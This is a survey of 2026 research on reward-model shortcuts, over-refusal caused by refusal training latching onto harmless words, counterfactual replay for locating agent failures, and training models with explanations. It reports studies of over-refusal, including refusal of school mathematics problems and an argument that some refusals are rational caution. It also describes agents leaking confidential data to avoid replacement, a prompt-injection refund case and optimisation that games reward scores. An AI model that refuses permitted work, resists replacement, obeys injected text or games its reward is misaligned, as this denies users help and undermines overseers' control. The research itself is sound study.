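*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) relies on rules for changing the surface of the preferred answer, such as making its formatting plainer, cutting padding or neutralizing its tone. During training, it measures how far each change moves the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. A pair whose lead shifts by 0.4 gets a weight of 0.6, or less if the preference reverses, and the weight never falls below 0.1. The model therefore learns less from pairs where its preference seems to depend on appearance.

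The timing of the check matters. When the researchers fixed the weights before training, accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench fell from 41.3% to 38.5%. The model had not formed its shortcuts at that point, so the check couldn't identify the pairs that would later encourage them.

CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains a reward model without anyone having to name a shortcut or a cause. The reward model splits its internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first part only. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever makes that prediction possible. A third network is trained to reconstruct the original summary from both parts, which prevents the model from discarding information.

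This procedure separates information that predicts preferences from information that doesn't, and a shortcut also predicts preferences. If length and quality always went together in the data, nothing in the training objective would keep length out of the predictive part. The method still did well in a test with an imperfect shortcut. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it independently, a model that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time, which is better than the reward models normally managed on this data. They then tested the models on data where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Planting the phrase lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

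The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score hardly varied between short and long solutions, but the researchers compared different solutions instead of lengthening the same one.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Test | Ordinary reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A list of shortcuts and a way to measure each | RewardBench | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| CROME | The qualities that matter, named by another model | RewardBench | 79.1% | 85.5% |
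| DynaCF | Rules for changing an answer's surface | RM-Bench | 69.0% and 72.2% | 73.1% and 74.2% |
| CausalRM | No named features | Dialogues from new sources | 59.7% | 62.3% |

The two DynaCF figures are for a smaller and a larger model. The rows can't be ranked because the methods started from different language models and training data.

Some of the gains hide losses or leave much of the problem in place. CROME's improvement was largest on safety questions, but on difficult conversations it scored 3.3 points below an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. In another training format, accuracy dropped by 19.8% for CROME and 21.5% for the earlier method when the test reworded answers without changing their meaning. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the smaller model was misled more often than not, and DynaCF raised its accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

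These tests have a more basic limit: they only measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers. The robot experiments showed that this can reveal little about what happens when a program optimises the score. CausalRM's experiments include a similar case in mathematics. A rival method, InfoRM, ranked solutions correctly 66.1% of the time, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the language model trained on InfoRM's scores solved only 48.0% of the test problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning, while the one trained on the ordinary scores solved 67.8%. The one trained on CausalRM's scores solved 74.0%.

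A program can check answers in mathematics, but for dialogue the researchers used another language model as the judge, which may share the reward model's bias toward length or a particular tone. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare failures, just as a clone's average error would hardly change if it got every emergency stop wrong.

### How refusals attach to harmless words

Developers also train language models directly to refuse harmful requests, using examples that pair such requests with refusals. Harmful requests also contain plenty of harmless material, and the model can learn to refuse in response to that too. This leads to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a model that declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

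*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example in which a user asks for help making a video with fake customer testimonials. The model should refuse, but the request also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". The model can't rule out either phrase as a reason to refuse until it sees that phrase in requests it should answer, just as an agent can't rule out the features present at its first penalty as causes until it sees them without a penalty.

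To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o find the harmless parts of each harmful training request and write a harmless request that kept them. They called these requests refusal triggers and checked that GPT-4o would answer each one. They then reworded the triggers in three steps, moving further from the original each time. A request about opening a filing cabinet and legally retrieving documents ended up as a general question about obtaining documents from an office.

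They tested these requests on a version of Llama 3 that originally refused almost nothing. Some training runs used only refusals, while others weighted refusals at 20% and helpful answers to harmless requests at 80%.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | After training on refusals only | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger as extracted | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
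| Some details removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim left | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may have learned to refuse everything. The last column is more informative, because that model was also trained on requests it should answer, and it still refused the closest matches most often. Rewording also made the requests sound more innocent, but that doesn't explain the difference. After subtracting the refusal rate before training, the increase is still 68 percentage points for the original triggers and 43 for the vaguest versions.

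The researchers also examined a second model, Llama 2, which represents each request internally as a list of numbers. For each of a set of harmless requests, they found the triggers with the most similar representations, measuring similarity by the angle between the two lists. Requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits the explanation, but the researchers only observed the similarity, so a shared topic could account for both the similarity and the refusal.

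To fix this, they used the triggers as examples of requests to answer. They replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 based on the triggers.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before safety training | With general examples | With trigger-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary harmless questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
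| Hard harmless requests from OR-Bench refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (average of three sets) | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

A small number of relevant examples helped far more than a large number of general ones, as one would expect if the model needed evidence about particular phrases. However, the model still refused most of the hard harmless requests, and it complied with harmful requests more often. The comparison is also with an extreme case, since no developer would release a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems.

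### Planting a refusal and measuring words

Kim and Kim came closer to an intervention by varying which word was paired with refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five words (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot). Every response explained what was wrong with the request. In each version of the training data, the responses for one word also began with a standard refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". Kim and Kim then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word.

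| Word in the harmless request | Answered when the refusals went with this word | Answered when they went with another word (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

On average, the model answered requests containing a word about 11 percentage points less often when refusals had accompanied that word. The gaps for "kill" and "money" are only about three requests each, but all five differences are in the same direction. The requests were the same in every version, so the position of the refusals must explain any real difference.

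The wording of the refusal may matter less than its regularity. When the researchers began every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model answered 44% of the harmless requests in a standard test, XSTest. It answered 39% with a standard refusal at the start and 71% with only the explanation. A fixed phrase that appears only with harmful requests seems to encourage the shortcut even if the phrase is friendly. (Training on explanations is a remedy in its own right and comes up again later.)

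Kim and Kim also examined which words most influenced how the model began its answer. When the training data included standard refusals, risky-sounding words had the most influence in 48 of 79 harmless requests, words with little meaning in 24, and words that conveyed what the person wanted in only 7.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured this sensitivity across a whole vocabulary in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added each of 71,583 words to harmless requests and recorded how far it moved the internal state of the model Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it furthest. They then added the ten highest-ranked words to 20 other harmless requests, which the model almost never refused on their own. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did.

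A word's effect depended on the rest of the request. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words when the model already tended to refuse a request, but above only 70% when it normally answered the request. Rankings also varied between models. The seven other models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the first model's, so a list of sensitive words for one model is only a rough guide to another.

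These results don't show that the model ignored the request's meaning. In 98.6% of the refusals caused by an added word, it treated the word as part of what the person wanted, so it may have misunderstood the request and refused what it thought the person was asking for. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from harmless requests in which only one word changed and the meaning stayed the same. Refusal rates differed by 3 to 28 percentage points between the two wordings, depending on the model, compared with at most 2 points for changes to words that had little influence.

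### Misattribution or reasonable caution

A model might also refuse harmless requests because it can't be sure they are harmless. If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Nearly all the requests refused near that threshold would be harmless, but like the robot's detours around every suspect, these refusals wouldn't require a false belief.

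*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that safer models also tend to refuse more harmless requests in OR-Bench, a large test of over-refusal. Cautious thresholds would produce that pattern, but so would refusal training that attaches more refusals to harmless words, so comparing models can't distinguish between the two explanations. The same paper reports that XSTest attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", which is sensitivity to particular words rather than to what the request means.

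Caution can't easily explain why a model refuses school mathematics problems, where the chance of harm is close to zero. It also doesn't explain Kim and Kim's result well, because moving the standard refusals from "drug" to "shoot" changed neither the danger of the harmless requests nor the damage from a mistake. The different results for wordings with the same meaning also suggest misattribution, though word choice can sometimes indicate what a person intends.

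The trigger-based remedy has more mixed results. If over-refusal came entirely from misattribution, correcting it need not make the model answer more harmful requests. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the model's average refusal rate for harmless requests fell from about 90% to 29%, but the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose by 3.9 percentage points. If one request in 100 is harmful and the test requests are typical, the new model is better unless answering a harmful request is more than about 1,500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That ratio is probably much lower for an ordinary harmful request, but it could be far higher for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

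A direct test would vary a request's wording, its chance of leading to harm, and the severity of that harm, one at a time. A cautious model should refuse more often as the chance or severity rises, and equally often when only the wording changes. A model that has attributed penalties to the wrong feature should refuse more or less often depending on the wording, even when the risk stays the same, and may miss a serious danger described in unfamiliar words. Most models would probably show both patterns, and the test would measure the strength of each. Zhang and colleagues varied the wording, but none of these experiments varied the severity of the harm independently of the wording.

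## Rerunning failures to find the step that caused them

A language model working as an agent carries out a task in steps, each consisting of some reasoning, an action such as a web search, and the result. When a run ends in a serious failure, the developers often have a complete record of it but no second example, and the mistake could be at any of dozens or even hundreds of steps. The parcel robot's owners have a similar problem after its fall, and they can't safely repeat the trip. But developers can often restart a software agent from the middle of a recorded run with one step changed, which researchers call counterfactual replay.

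### Causes and symptoms

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but that action only carries out the decision it made in the previous step.

Researchers usually look for the decisive step, most commonly defined as the earliest step where replacing the recorded action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success.

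The steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. Error messages and repeated attempts are easier to notice than one plausible click, so a search for the most suspicious step tends to pick one that came after the mistake. The researchers call this downstream contamination.

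*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. Two people labelled every failure, starting from draft labels by Claude Opus 4.6. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, was beyond recovery by about step 12, and showed a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. "Beyond recovery" means only that the agent did not recover in the recorded run, since the researchers did not restart it to test whether it could recover.

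### Finding the step by reading the record

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains records of failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. People marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, and a language model has to identify both from the record. According to Shah, the best early result was about 14% of steps identified correctly.

The prompt caused part of the difficulty. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*DoVer*, 2025) numbered the steps and repeated the instructions that the human annotators had received, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the benchmark from 6% to 24%. They also reviewed 29 of the human labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14, the system had attempted the task several times, and each attempt could contain its own mistake. In seven, including some of the same cases, they found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched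 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Later benchmarks create failures whose cause is known in advance. *AgenTracer* produced labelled failures by replaying runs and inserting faults, and used these failures to train a small model to find errors. *Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserts one error. It contains 12,326 failures made this way.

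*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the original benchmark and the text part of the new one. The original benchmark has one set of runs with at most ten turns and another that averages about 50.

| How the step was chosen | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole record at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
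| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast, a trained method | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

Scores are higher on Who&When Pro partly because the test is easier. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, which suggests that many runs are short, and reading the whole record at once does little better. An inserted error may also be easier to recognise than one the agent made itself. ReCast scored 91.4% after training on other failures from the same benchmark, so that score doesn't show how well it would find natural mistakes in a new system.

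### Counterfactual replay, step by step

Shah models a run as a chain of causes. Each action depends on what the agent has read and done so far, and on chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Each tool result depends on the action, and the outcome depends on the whole run. To test one step, a developer does the following:

1. Restore the state the agent was in just before the step, including its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages.
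2. Have the same model choose that step again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, choosing every later step afresh.
4. Score the outcome, and repeat the process many times to estimate the failure rate.

In Pearl's notation, the result estimates P(failure | do(redraw step k)). The developer can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model. Redrawing the step is the basic test because it adds no outside information. It applies the idea behind counterfactual credit assignment in training to a finished run.

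Suppose an agent fails in 18 of 20 reruns that keep the recorded step, and in 4 of 20 that replace it. The estimated effect of the step is

18/20 − 4/20 = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

or 70 percentage points. Twenty reruns of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty. With Wilson's method, which Shah also uses for failure rates, the 95% confidence interval is 70% to 97% with the step kept and 8% to 42% with it replaced. Combining the two gives an effect of between about 40 and 84 points. The step clearly matters, but its effect could be half or twice as large as another estimate within that range. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many reruns.

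Testing every step also produces false alarms. If 50 steps have no effect, two or three of their 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance.

### Second chances at later steps

Rerunning from an early step gives the agent another chance at every later step. Shah compares the reruns with the recorded run, which failed, so an early step can seem responsible for the failure only because a later step came out differently in the rerun.

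Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects whether the run fails. That step goes wrong 30% of the time, and when it does, the run always fails. In the recorded run, the second step went wrong.

| Step | Failure rate when redrawn | Fall from the recorded failure | Failure rate when kept and later steps redrawn | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70 points | 30% | 0 |
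| 2 | 30% | 70 points | 100% | 70 points |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Comparing reruns with the recorded failure makes step 1 appear just as responsible as step 2. Shah solves this by blaming the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which is step 2. Another solution is to compare reruns that redraw a step with reruns that keep it, as in the 18-out-of-20 example. Both sets redraw the later steps, so any difference between them comes from the step itself.

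These two solutions can identify different steps. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 2, and a check at step 5 would catch it 30% of the time but misses it in the recorded run. Shah's rule selects the check, because that was the last chance to rescue the run, while the usual definition of the decisive step selects the original error. Comparing kept and redrawn steps divides responsibility between them. If the error occurs in 30% of runs, the chance of success is 79% at the start, 30% after the error and zero after the missed check, so the error accounts for 49 percentage points of the drop and the missed check for 30.

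Some failures happen only when two mistakes combine. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) criticises tests of single steps for missing these compound errors. Shah handles them with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among joint contributors. The method adds the recorded steps one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much each step raises the failure rate.

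In Shah's example, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The failure rate is 9% if the agent redraws both steps, 30% if it keeps one recorded mistake, and 100% if it keeps both. Keeping a mistake therefore adds 21 points if the other step is redrawn and 70 if the other mistake is also kept, for an average of 45.5. The two averages add up to 91 points, the whole difference between 9% and 100%. Testing each step only while keeping the other mistake would give 70 points each, or 140 in total. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter.

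The number of combinations doubles with each added step and exceeds a million at 20 steps, so the program samples orders at random. Keeping a late action after changing an earlier one can produce a run that makes no sense, such as one where the agent opens a file it never created. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on small artificial examples with known answers.

### Where real runs were lost

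Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to study real failures. Their main agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B to fix software bugs. They restarted it from many points in 47 of its failed runs and used each task's own tests to check whether it then succeeded. From the results, they estimated how the chance of success changed during each run, and they defined the decisive step as the one where it fell the most.

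They made eight restarts at every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then added more wherever the success rate changed sharply. They used an average of 331 restarts per failure. Only 13 of the 47 runs had the full 32 restarts on both sides of the largest fall in success rate, so the exact position of that fall is less certain in the other 34.

Four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, then read the same records and tried to mark the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models marked. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did so in only one, but the chance of success also did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels.

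Locating the failure wrongly lowered the agent's expected success rate. If the agent abandoned each run at the point the curves indicated and started again with its remaining steps, the rate rose from 44% to 57%. If it did so at the step a model had marked, the rate fell by 3 to 8 points.

Some of the marked steps may have been harmful. With 16 restarts on each side, a real fall in the success rate from 50% to 40% would look like no fall about a third of the time. A step can also be a mistake without lowering the chance of success much, either because the agent would probably have corrected it or because the agent nearly always makes it. If an agent makes the same fatal mistake in 90% of runs, its chance of success before that step is only 10%, so the mistake can lower it by at most 10 points.

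Resampling steps from the same model is poorly suited to finding habitual errors, because the model tends to repeat them. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the agent failed 28 of the 150 tasks in all eight of its first attempts, so there was no drop in success rate to locate. A developer would need to substitute a better action than the agent usually chooses.

### Testing a repair

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the responsible steps by rerunning failures with corrections. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the method holds the step responsible if at least one makes the run succeed. It keeps the smallest successful correction. Across four benchmarks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

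CausalFlow repaired 52.4% of failures in school mathematics but only 21.9% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions where the agent often lacked the necessary information. In programming, it repaired 41.2%. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its answer repaired 80.3% of the programming failures, but with larger changes.

In the two web-search benchmarks, a language model predicted whether each corrected run would succeed, but the runs were not carried out. A manual check of 30 repairs from each benchmark found that about 9 in 10 were sound. The model proposing corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Removing that answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 points, to nearly zero. This suggests that many repairs there depended on knowing the answer, which developers may not have after a real failure.

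DoVer, Ma and colleagues' method, works on systems where one agent directs others. It divides the record of a failed run into attempts at the task and asks a language model to name the step it suspects caused the failure in each. It then edits the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the system three times. The reruns succeeded 18% of the time on Who&When tasks, 28% on easier tasks of a similar kind, and 49% on mathematics problems. Several edits could sometimes repair the same failure, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited step was the only cause.

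Many tests gave no clear answer because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. On Who&When tasks, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive. In one, DoVer told a browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no command for this and scrolled down only one page. After the researchers added such a command and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

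Neither method's score subtracts the successes that would have occurred without a repair. If unedited reruns succeed 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three reruns with useless corrections will succeed, which is enough for CausalFlow to label the step a cause. DoVer requires two successes out of three to confirm a suspected cause, which at that rate would happen by chance about 10% of the time. Reruns with the step unchanged would show how large this problem is.

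### Cheaper methods without reruns

Two other methods avoid reruns by passing the record through an open language model and examining the numbers it computes internally for each step. SOAP, from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, scores each step by how unusual its numbers are compared with those from other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much each step draws on earlier ones, to pass part of a late step's score back to the steps it depended on. On the short Who&When runs, this second stage raised accuracy from 39% to 48%. ReCast, from Jin and colleagues, instead trains a network on labelled failures to pick out the decisive step.

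| Method | Work per failure | What it needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Many reruns for each step tested | A way to score outcomes | Correct on small artificial examples |
| Success curves (Shen and colleagues) | 331 restarts on average | Exact replay and automatic tests | Success rose from 44% to 57% |
| CausalFlow | Up to three corrections per step | A checker, and usually the right answer | 42.7% of failures repaired |
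| DoVer | About 4 to 12 reruns | Saved states to restart from | 18% to 49% of reruns succeeded |
| SOAP | No reruns | Other failed runs, with step labels for tuning | 48% and 34% of Who&When labels matched |
| ReCast | No reruns | 1,496 labelled failures | 45% and 33% of Who&When labels matched |

SOAP's small lead over ReCast is not good evidence that it is the better method. Its researchers tuned it on part of Who&When and tested it on only 63 short and 29 long runs, while ReCast was trained on other data and tested on nearly the whole benchmark. More seriously, both scores measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, and Ma and colleagues doubted about half of the labels in their sample. These methods could still save work by suggesting which steps to rerun first.

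### The case for actually running the counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished record cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose that researchers who blame a failure on something in an agent's history should restore the agent partway through the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They also accept a method that uses fewer resources if researchers have checked it against cases tested this way.

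They also want researchers to measure how faithfully the restored system reproduces the original when nothing has changed. In their own test, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each saved state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

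The final scores were the same in all cases, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it doesn't show that such differences change what real agents do. Estimating failure rates may not require exact reproduction if the restored runs fail as often as continuations of the original run would.

Their survey suggests that few researchers meet the standard. Two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures. One identified a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other identified three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp consider Causal Agent Replay the closest to their standard, but note that Shah does not report how often replayed actions matched the originals.

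Editing an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent did. If the agent deleted a file by mistake, a developer can remove the deletion from the messages the agent sees, but the file is still missing. The rerun measures the effect of remembering the deletion, not the effect of the deletion itself. To measure both, the developer has to restart from before the file was deleted.

### Failures that reruns cannot explain

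Developers can't take back a bank transfer or an email to repeat an experiment, so they have to replace the real tools with simulated ones, as Shah does. A rerun becomes unreliable once the agent tries something the simulator's makers didn't expect.

Even in a closed software environment, exact replay often fails. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. Language models on shared servers can also give different outputs to the same input, even with their randomness setting at zero, because rounding errors depend on what else the server is processing.

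It is also hard to assign blame when a failure has several sufficient causes. Suppose two steps both went wrong, either mistake alone would have ruined the run, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing one step while keeping the other never prevents the failure, so neither seems to matter. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 100% to 51%. Shapley values divide those 49 percentage points equally between the steps, while a success curve assigns all of them to the earlier step, because the run was already lost when the second mistake occurred.

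A rare failure may hardly ever recur when the run is repeated. An exact replay would reproduce it every time, but a language model samples its output anew at each step, and the failure may have depended on something outside the record, such as a busy server. Suppose a run fails in 1% of reruns when a certain step is kept and in 0.1% when that step is resampled. Keeping the step makes failure ten times as likely, but a developer would need about 1,000 reruns of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all 50 steps of a record this way would take about 50,000 reruns, even though the reruns that keep one step can also serve as the reruns that resample the next. Slowing the server on purpose could reveal the cause much sooner, but the developer would have to suspect the server already.

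## Telling the learner why it was penalised

If the parcel robot's owners know why it fell, they can tell it that the water made its wheels slip, without rerunning the trip. Many players of Planets and Pirates changed their strategy once they had this kind of information, although others ignored it.

An explanation can separate confounded features, which observation alone cannot do. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the water and the red sign being the cause, and its owners name the right one 95% of the time. If they say "the water", their answer multiplies the odds in favour of the water by 0.95/0.05, or 19. One reliable explanation can also rule out 1,000 irrelevant features at once, which would otherwise take about fifteen penalties.

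### Agents that predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this with reinforcement learning agents in simulated rooms. Each room contained four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object.

During training, the software that ran the room also generated short explanations. Some described the object in front of the agent, and others came after a choice and identified the features that made it right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations as an extra task and didn't receive them as input. The same network predicted the explanations and chose the objects, so learning to predict the word "green" also helped it represent colour when choosing.

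In the main test of confounded features, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn the reward by following any of the three. Some agents had no explanations, while others had explanations that mentioned only one feature. The researchers then separated the features, so that one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture and the fourth no unique feature.

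| Feature | Agents without explanations that followed it | Agents that followed it after explanations about it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are shares of choices, averaged over three training runs per condition. Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest feature to learn. The rewards were the same in every condition, so the explanations must account for the difference.

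Explanations also helped when the features were not confounded. In the 3D rooms, agents with explanations chose correctly 92.7% of the time, while those without did so 29.5% of the time, little better than guessing. In the simpler 2D rooms, the figures were 91.3% and 61.9%. Agents without explanations mostly learned to use position and colour, and failed when the odd one out differed in shape or texture.

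Giving the agents explanations as input was no better than giving them none, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it must predict. Using the explanations as both input and prediction target was worse than using them only as a target, since the agent could copy the answer from its input. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help.

Lampinen and colleagues then showed that explanations can help an agent learn to find causes for itself. In each episode, only one feature determined the reward, and the agent had to discover which. It had three trials with a "magic wand" that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. If it made an object unique in colour and then earned a reward for choosing it, colour determined the reward. A fourth trial, without the wand, was worth ten times as much.

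Each use of the wand is an intervention. On the harder version, agents trained with explanations succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for those trained without them, which is no better than guessing. The explanations named the right feature during training, but the agents never received them as input, so they still had to work out the answer in each new episode.

The software had access to the rules of the task, so its explanations were always correct. It also gave the agents many explanations, which they needed because they were learning the language at the same time as the task. An agent that receives one rare penalty would get only one explanation. The experiments also had no severe penalties, since a wrong choice earned nothing.

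### Pointing out what matters

Outside a simulator, a person usually has to provide the explanation. *CIVIL* describes a way to do this while teaching a robot arm by demonstration. Suppose a bowl always stands to the left of the coffee cup. A robot that copies the demonstrations may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl rather than for the cup. The researchers saw this with existing methods, and the robot could no longer make coffee when they removed the bowl.

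In this method, the teacher attaches physical markers to the objects that matter, here the cup and the coffee machine, and gives spoken-style descriptions such as "pick up the cup". The robot uses both to learn which parts of its camera images to rely on. After training, it no longer needs the markers or descriptions. Markers are useful because people can't easily describe everything they respond to, such as the exact angle at which they approach a cup.

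In simulations and on a real arm, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives, especially in situations that differed from the demonstrations. Adding the markers took time, but the robots still learned the task better with them when total teaching time was the same.

The method assumes that people know what they are responding to. If a teacher forgets to mark something important, the robot may learn to ignore it. That could be serious, judging by the feeding robot that spilled the food its reward model couldn't detect.

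### Reasons for a rule

Language models have already learned what the words in an explanation mean, so they should need fewer examples than Lampinen and colleagues' agents. Experiments from 2026 suggest that giving a language model reasons can change what it learns from the same data.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, each copy had trained on documents that gave a different reason for these preferences. One reason was that affordable things are better, and the other was a preference for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As with the unique objects, the data fitted both lessons and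 the explanation determined which one the model learned.

The researchers also tried this on a safety problem. An AI agent working for a company discovers that the company may replace it, and it can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The model Qwen2.5-32B did something harmful in 68% of these tests and Qwen3-32B in 54%. Training on example conversations with written reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Training first on documents that explained the principles, and then on example conversations, reduced them to 5% and 7%. But with far more example conversations, the two approaches did about equally well on Qwen3-32B, so explanations may mainly reduce the amount of data a model needs.

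Li and colleagues compared reasons with rules by writing three documents containing the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons were better at preventing one error, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this error fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with extra rules.

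Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations that tempted it to act unethically. When every example showed the model resisting the temptation, its rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also tended to discuss the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

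This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the researchers produced the second set of examples by giving the model extra instructions, which could have improved the responses in other ways. However, another result suggests that the model was learning more than how to behave in one type of test. A set of examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size. This result depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

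These studies mostly used examples of good behaviour, not penalties. Kim and Kim's refusal experiment is closer to using penalties, because it trained a model to reject harmful requests. There too, training on explanations alone left the model more willing to answer harmless requests, but much of that benefit probably came from removing the fixed opening phrase.

### Instructions that change the lesson

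Developers can also use an explanation to limit what a model learns from training. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Because every answer had both habits, the model would ordinarily learn both, but adding one sentence to every training example changed which one it learned. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish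 without capitals.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal account. The instruction's effect on a response y to a question x is

A = log P(y | x, instruction) − log P(y | x, no instruction)

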